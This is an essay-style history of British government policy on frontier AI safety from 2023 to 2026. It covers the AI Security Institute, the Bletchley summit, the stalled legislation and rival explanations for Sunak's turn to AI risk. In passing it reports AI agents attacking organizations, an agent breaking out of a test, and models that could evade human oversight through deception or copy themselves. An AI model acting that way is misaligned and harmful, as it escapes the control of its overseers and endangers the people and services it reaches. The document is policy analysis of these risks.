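The *International AI Safety Report*, which countries had agreed at Bletchley to support, did much to spread the idea of loss of control. About 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, and 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers. According to Rachovitsa, the report classed loss of control as a "malfunction", alongside bias and unreliability. A government that rejected the idea of a power-seeking AI could accept that category. Because experts wrote the report, governments did not have to agree on each sentence as they had with the Declaration.

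AISI provided the report's secretariat, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, so the report was not wholly independent of Britain's turn to frontier AI safety. It is better evidence that Britain spread its concern to other countries than that they reached the same view by themselves.

Other parts of the British state also took up the subject. In 2024, guidance for British regulators advised that people must be able to intervene in an AI system and interrupt it, however safe or autonomous it was. The government later commissioned RAND, the American research institute, to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In its July 2025 report, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of such incidents and criteria for detecting them, which they evidently still lacked nearly two years after Bletchley.

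In his annual threat update in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The government's security assessment of October 2023 had left this danger out, but MI5 now treated it as a future risk to plan for.

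Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted that warning in his question for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. Three weeks earlier Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, had said in a written answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Like officials in the 2023 discussion paper, he attributed the concern to experts and gave no government estimate of the danger.

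The tone changed after AI agents attacked real organizations in 2026. That October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) identified "AI loss of control risk", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, as a risk that stronger cyber security rules might cover. Officials had in mind hospitals and utilities, and near misses that operators could report and learn from.

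By 2026 officials were using "loss of control" for events that people could contain, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test. Nick Bostrom had written about a much larger danger, one that would leave nobody able to report it or learn from it. The term probably lasted partly because it could describe both. A civil servant who thought human extinction far-fetched could still write an emergency plan for an agent that ignored its instructions.

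The larger danger came up again on 29 November, when AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the use of AI to build better AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable systems without any human involvement. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, is much like the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI systems might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted their statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

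Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and promised to make this central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited Sunak with establishing AISI and called it "a global asset".

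AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He changed his mind after talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies, and after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said had involved AI tools. Sunak had also heard from company heads before he changed course in 2023, but Burnham, unlike Sunak, could turn to a government institute with three years of testing experience.

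### The missing law

Ministers' promises of a law on frontier AI became vaguer as official concern grew.

| Date | What ministers said or did |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour's manifesto promises binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" |
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, repeats the promise |
| January 2025 | The government says it intends to put AISI on a legal footing and consult on legislation |
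| March 2025 | A minister says that a public consultation will begin "in due course" |
| June 2025 | The *Guardian* reports that ministers have put off a short bill in favor of a broader one in the next session of Parliament |
| December 2025 | Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, prefers to act in "specific areas" over "a big all-encompassing bill" |
| September 2026 | The government declines to support a ban on superintelligence |
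| October 2026 | Narayan, by then AI minister, says "We will legislate wherever necessary" |
| November 2026 | Burnham proposes an international agreement, and the only bill he names is about cyber security |

The September decision followed a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, who asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A ban would go much further than the rules promised in Labour's manifesto, so ministers could have rejected it and still kept that promise. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

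A committee of MPs from three parties described the result on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs wrote that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI "is not a regulator". They listed ten gaps, including the lack of:

- legal power to obtain models for testing
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
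- power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

Markus Anderljung and his co-authors had made much the same case in July 2023. More than three years later, none of their main legal proposals had become British law.

The lack of legal power had practical consequences. In September 2026 the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month AISI wrote that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited "the conversations we've had" but conceded that a country relying on other people's technology cannot assume any arrangement is permanent, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI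 models, minister says*.

A law might not have solved this, because a British court would find it hard to force an American company to defy its own government. The MPs noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. But the European Union has passed rules that cover foreign developers who sell in its market, so location alone doesn't explain why Britain had no such rules. TIME observed in 2025 that Labour was also reluctant to antagonize companies that could expand or withdraw investment.

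Setting an agenda was easier than passing a law. Sunak needed a budget, a summit and a few dozen specialists, and none of these obliged a company to do anything it had not agreed to. The specialists then gave later prime ministers advice and a reason to stay interested, so the agenda could outlast Sunak. To pass a law, ministers would have had to decide which models it covered, how much risk was acceptable and who could order a company to stop. Researchers at the existential-risk centers had offered answers to some of these questions, but successive governments put off deciding.

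Burnham's plan in November 2026 followed the same pattern. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He hoped the G20 countries would turn them into a "Manchester Compact" by November 2027. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and protecting public services, though the government did not say how much would go to AISI.

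The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, comes closest to a legal response. It would require essential services such as hospitals to report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centers under the rules. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She thought that even the proposed reporting of AI incidents might apply only to victims, such as a hospital attacked by an AI agent, and not to the company that built the agent.

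## Competing explanations of the government's change

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government created a body to test AI and made loss of control of AI an official concern. Two later prime ministers kept both, but people still disagree about why Sunak's government took them up. Some credit or blame existential-risk researchers and their allies. Others point to progress in AI, the AI companies, or Sunak's desire for a legacy and a role for Britain after Brexit.

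### The case for the centers and the wider network

Politico made this case most fully on 14 September 2023. Its reporter argued that government advisers sympathetic to effective altruism had helped push existential risk up the agenda, as had company heads in close contact with Sunak whose firms had long-standing ties to the movement. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and became one of its critics, told Politico that its members see only two possible outcomes from superintelligent AI: "if it's not utopia, it's annihilation". People who believe that have a strong reason to get into government early, and most other AI problems will seem minor to them.

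The best evidence is personal ties, including some that Politico found and the Taskforce's official biographies left out. David Krueger, who helped plan the Taskforce's research, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to reduce the risk of extinction from out-of-control AI, and described himself as "EA-adjacent". The PhD students he advised included Nitarshan Rajkumar, the technology department's first frontier AI researcher. In June Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, urged the audience at an effective altruism conference in London to consider a job or secondment in government.

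If Sunak got his concern from the company heads, they may have got theirs from the movement. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars from people and organizations in the movement. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, was an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors.

A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy, and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The word "core" leaves open the possibility that he sympathised with it. But Clifford's conference speech is better evidence for the denial than the spokesperson's statement. He told the audience that most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk and safety that most of his listeners knew. This suggests that Clifford, one of the network's best-placed friends, did not think it had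 already won over the government.

Politico's broader claims were weaker. It treated FHI, CSER, GovAI and CLTR as parts of one lobbying network. It also wrote that effective altruists broadly wanted superintelligent AI "at all costs", although it linked the movement to the letter calling for a pause.

### The case for AI progress

Haydn Belfield of CSER gave Politico the opposite explanation: "I just think the world's gotten worse." On this view, the researchers' advice stayed much the same while AI changed.

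Academic work on the British case gives him some support. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis that followed the release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. She also gives weight to ideas, since policymakers were responding to a "frame of threat" as well as to the software, and someone had to persuade them that chatbots were a sign of danger to humanity.

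Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* also starts from ChatGPT and compares the first international initiatives on generative AI, from the G7, the OECD and the British summit. Lobbying in London could hardly explain why all three began within a year of ChatGPT's release.

In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, to describe how insiders experienced the shock in government. He reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice in early 2023. Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, about superintelligence. Hinton worried most about persuasion. He asked what a superintelligence could get people to do if Donald Trump could send a crowd to the Capitol by tweeting.

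Dunn dates the two warnings only loosely, but their timing matters. If both came before 29 March, ministers heard them and still called the danger improbable in the white paper. That would mean neither a startling demonstration nor a famous scientist was enough to change their position without the public alarm that followed.

### The case for the AI companies

Andrea Miotti of the AI safety company Conjecture called the story one of "regulatory capture". He thought close ties with the companies had made part of the effective altruism movement "very subservient" to them. His charge therefore covers the wider network as well as the companies, and would be compatible with much of Politico's evidence.

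The companies certainly had access to the government. Dunn reports that Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, learned that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for them to brief the British government as well. The three company heads met Sunak on 24 May, two weeks before he announced the summit, and by one account they suggested holding it.

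The result also suited the companies. Quartz noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. When the companies refused to hand over their model weights, officials dropped the request, which TIME called an early lesson in who held the real power. Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on Musk's platform, and Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, asked whether Downing Street had needed to yield so much to him.

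Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that the movement served the companies, and told Politico that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed. This is a good argument against the idea that companies invented the concern, but it doesn't rule out that the concern later had commercial use.

A better objection is that the companies did not all want the same thing. One former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg of Meta had complained about the focus on safety, saying, "You're putting people off AI." Companies that wanted only light regulation already had it in the March white paper. The ones that warned Sunak must have either wanted something more, such as influence over later rules, or believed their own warnings.

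### The case for Sunak's own aims

Before the summit, Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. Afterwards Gill added that Sunak might also have been thinking about his own future, since some people expected him to look for a job in Silicon Valley. Sunak's later work for Anthropic and Microsoft makes this suggestion more plausible but doesn't prove what his motives were in 2023.

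National ambition may have mattered as much as personal ambition. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase that Ritchie and colleagues quote. Britain lacked the American government's influence over AI companies and the EU's power to set rules for a large market. Dunn argues that, because Britain also had no leading model of its own, Sunak "had no choice" but to bring others together.

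The New Statesman wrote during the summit that post-Brexit Britain might become the next Geneva or Reykjavik, a place where larger powers meet. It also suggested that Sunak wanted light regulation to attract AI companies' European headquarters. Observers quoted by ITPro Today saw the summit as an attempt to regain lost influence and as an economic calculation.

Gill himself made the main counterargument. He thought Sunak should be taken at his word, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. A prime minister can also want a legacy and believe in the cause, and his public statements will look the same whether he has one motive or both.

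### How to test the explanations

Process tracing is a method for choosing between explanations of a single case. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about the sequence of meetings, documents and decisions, then looks for evidence of it.

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of evidence. A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet. If a group caused a decision, for example, it must have had some way to reach the decision-makers. Passing this test proves little, because many groups had access. A smoking gun is evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as an official text containing a sentence copied from a group. Finding one strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find one doesn't rule out influence, since most conversations leave no written trace.

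| Explanation | Hoop test | Possible smoking gun | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centers and wider network | They could reach decision-makers before the summit decision | Official texts that copy their wording | Few known contacts before June; close copying in September |
| AI progress | Other governments that saw the same systems also acted | Officials cited the new systems as their reason | Several governments acted; Clifford cited GPT-4 and its successors |
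| The AI companies | They had access to Sunak and could accept the result | Officials changed a plan because companies objected | The meeting of 24 May; the abandoned request for weights |
| Sunak's aims | He made the main choices himself | He chose a subject because it gave Britain a distinct role | His own account; his technology envoy's explanation of the summit's subject |

Each explanation passes its hoop test, though the one about the centers barely does. The strongest pieces of evidence concern different decisions. Copied wording helps explain a definition, and the argument over model weights helps explain the terms of testing, but neither explains why Sunak called a summit. There is therefore good reason to judge the four outcomes separately.

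John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered a way to combine such causes in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He thought governments change course when three things coincide: a problem officials feel they must address, a proposal specialists have already worked out, and favorable politics. The opportunity is usually brief, and people he called policy entrepreneurs use it to attach their proposals to the current problem.

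Kingdon also distinguished problems from conditions, which people know about but do not feel obliged to act on. Extreme AI risk was a condition that ministers planned to monitor in March 2023, but it had become a problem by June. Sunak, in office for less than eight months, was free to adopt it as his own issue. Clifford and Hogarth fit the role of policy entrepreneurs.

Several proposals already existed, and not all came from the research centers. House of Lords members had suggested a global summit in 2018. The government had its vaccine taskforce as a precedent. Shevlane and colleagues had worked out how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wanted ten times as much new public computing power as ministers had planned, as part of a bid for global leadership.

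Kingdon's model is weak because it can fit almost any policy change after the fact. But it suggests a testable hypothesis, that the shock of AI progress caused the government to act and the centers' work shaped what it did. If so, little should have happened in Britain before the shock, the government's choices should resemble the centers' proposals, and countries without similar advisers should have chosen differently.

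### Britain before 2023

Britain had all three centers by 2018, and its government knew about their concerns by 2021. The government wrote a sentence about non-aligned AI and promised to assess long-term risks, but did not publish an assessment. The difference between 2021 and 2023 therefore supports the first half of the hypothesis.

However, the prime minister also changed. Boris Johnson resigned in 2022, Liz Truss served for 49 days, and Sunak took office weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the technology from the effect of a new prime minister who understood Silicon Valley better than most of his colleagues.

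The centers' advice was also different in 2021, when they had no detailed scheme for testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, partly because no model yet worried officials enough for them to want one. AI progress may have improved the centers' proposals as well as making officials more receptive to them.

### The United States, the European Union and Japan in 2023

These governments saw the same new systems, but had different advisers and powers.

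| | Earlier advice or policy | Response to generative AI | What confounds the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, urged the country in 2021 to win the AI race | Voluntary company commitments in July 2023; an executive order in October requiring reports on the most advanced models | It was home to most of the leading companies and much of the wider network |
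| European Union | An expert group on ethics and rights, set up in 2018; a draft AI law | Rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | A law was already under way, and the EU's market gave it power over foreign companies |
| Japan | International work on AI principles | As chair of the G7, led the Hiroshima process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers | The texts belonged to seven countries and the EU, so they are a poor guide to Japan's own preferences |

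Every government did something, which supports the explanation that AI progress caused the change. Institutions explain much of what each one did. The EU amended a bill it already had. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the European Parliament added general-purpose systems in June 2023, and negotiators later agreed on a category for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Japan worked through the G7, which it chaired that year.

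Washington put less emphasis on extinction than London did. Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, and President Biden's order was similarly broad. Yet biosecurity was one of the few subjects the order addressed specifically. CSIS noted that the order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data at a lower level of computing power than other models.

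The existential-risk ideas that British critics traced to Oxford and Cambridge were also reaching other governments, through an international group of researchers and companies. The American order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July. It also defined the models of concern partly by their potential to evade human control through deception, an example from the same paper. The G7's code asked developers to consider whether models might copy themselves.

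The countries were not independent cases, because they negotiated with one another throughout the year. The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and a British official told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Washington had shared the plan months earlier. TIME reports that Singapore and Japan also copied the British institute. Later responses can't show what these governments would have done without Britain's example.

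The February 2025 summit in France provides another comparison. AI was much more capable than in 2023, and the researchers were still active. Yet banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the program sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, offers several possible reasons for the loss of interest, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition.

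AI progress alone does not easily explain this, and a network that could steer governments at will explains it even less well. It suggests that the host's aims had a large effect on a summit's focus.

### Why the government acted

The evidence strongly suggests that AI progress was a necessary cause of the change. Years of advice had not made the British government treat the issue as urgent, and several governments with different advisers acted once ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

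The release of GPT-4 was probably not a sufficient cause of the government's change, because the model was already public when ministers published the white paper. Sunak's language changed in the last week of May, around the time he met the heads of the AI companies and after Hinton's resignation. There is moderately strong evidence that the company heads and Hinton turned a general interest in AI into a reason for a prime minister to act.

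The evidence that the centers directly influenced the government is weak. No published account of April to early June describes anyone from FHI, CSER or GovAI attending a meeting with Sunak.

The indirect route is more plausible. Company heads had read about existential risk, and some of their firms had funding from people concerned about it. Without Nick Bostrom's work, they might have described the danger in other terms. But Alan Turing and others had described machines escaping control long before him, and Hinton's public alarm came from watching the systems improve. Nobody has shown that a particular piece of research at the centers led to the decision in Downing Street.

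### Why it chose a taskforce and a summit

The hypothesis is weaker here because neither instrument came from the centers. It explains the turn to testing somewhat better, since the wider network supplied a method and several of the partners.

Even so, some of the officials' reasons for testing models did not depend on any theory of existential risk. Clifford said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that private companies did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and that competition would push companies to spend less time on testing. At the same hearing, the official Emran Mian said that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, not five years as Neil Lawrence had understood, and that the government would maintain that level of funding to the end of the decade.

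Sunak's aims best explain the summit, and the evidence for this is strong. The committee that reviewed his job at Anthropic called him "the driving force" behind the event in a letter that the UK government published. A summit suited a country with diplomatic experience and little power over the AI companies, and he could hold one before the next election. The company heads may have suggested it, but Sunak, unlike them, needed Britain to host it.

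Whether Sunak wanted a legacy or feared a catastrophe makes little difference to this judgment, because either motive would have led him to the same choice. His legacy, however, did depend on whether the project lasted. Gill wrote in October 2023 that the gamble would succeed if, within three years, Britain led an international network modeled on the UN's climate panel. AISI now provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AISI as the "anchor" of Britain's leadership in international talks on AI.

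Capture by the companies is a better candidate for explaining what the government left out. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risk published around the time of the summit, set criteria in advance for judging the outcome. The outcome would be "insufficient" if delegates endorsed only voluntary measures that failed to address extinction, and "adequate" only if they agreed that the risk existed and that governments must limit further scaling. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned catastrophic harm but not extinction, and it contained no limits on scaling.

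People who wanted binding controls got much less than a dominant lobby would have, while the companies got an arrangement they could accept. But Sunak's government had ruled out new legislation before it took up extreme risk, and it still had economic reasons to avoid legislating. The evidence does not show how far the outcome was due to pressure from the companies and how far to a preference ministers already held.

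### Why it defined the subject as frontier models

The Taskforce's September definition of frontier AI is the strongest public evidence, though not proof, that existential-risk research influenced the government. It was nearly a copy of the definition in a July paper by GovAI's Anderljung and colleagues, which CLTR had presented at No. 10.

The government then changed its definition for the summit to one much closer to the companies' own. Company employees had also helped write the July paper, so it would be misleading to credit only the centers or only industry. There is strong evidence that researchers and companies together supplied the term and the definitions. There is moderate evidence that GovAI and CLTR made an important difference to how officials understood the term.

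American and European officials also created categories for the most advanced models and used computing power to define them, which limits how much of Britain's change can be credited to the existential-risk research centers. The British government had asked about tracking computing power in its March 2023 white paper, before either frontier paper appeared. Once a few companies were training enormous general-purpose models, officials would probably have found some way to single them out. The centers may have affected the name and timing of the British category more than the basic idea.

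### Why it named misuse and loss of control

The two risks need different explanations. Almost every side was concerned about misuse. Existential-risk researchers had written about it in 2018, intelligence agencies already dealt with hackers and terrorists, and Hogarth and the companies were worried too. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that attendees fell into three camps. Some feared extinction, some were optimists, and others, whom he called "securo-pragmatists", saw a series of manageable security problems. The last two camps could accept misuse as a subject without believing that machines would escape human control. The British government would probably have chosen misuse even if the centers had never existed.

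By contrast, there is strong evidence that existential-risk research made loss of control available as a subject. This includes the centers' research, because officials relied on Bostrom for a central step in the argument. There is only moderate evidence that the wider network helped put the subject on the agenda. Company heads and prominent scientists were giving the same warning with more authority, and Clifford was talking about it by June.

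American and G7 officials included versions of the danger in longer lists of risks, but Britain was unusual in making it one of two main subjects. Sunak's aims probably explain much of that prominence, since his envoy said he wanted to avoid repeating other forums' work. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes Bletchley's narrow focus as a complement to broader discussions at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. The emphasis changed when another country took over as host.

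The hypothesis holds in part for this outcome. Researchers at the centers helped create the idea, but a wider group brought it to ministers, and the host decided how much space to give it. Nobody has published the drafts that led to the agenda of 25 September. The centers would deserve more credit if one of those drafts followed a paper from GovAI or CSER, and less if it followed a note from Clifford or a company.
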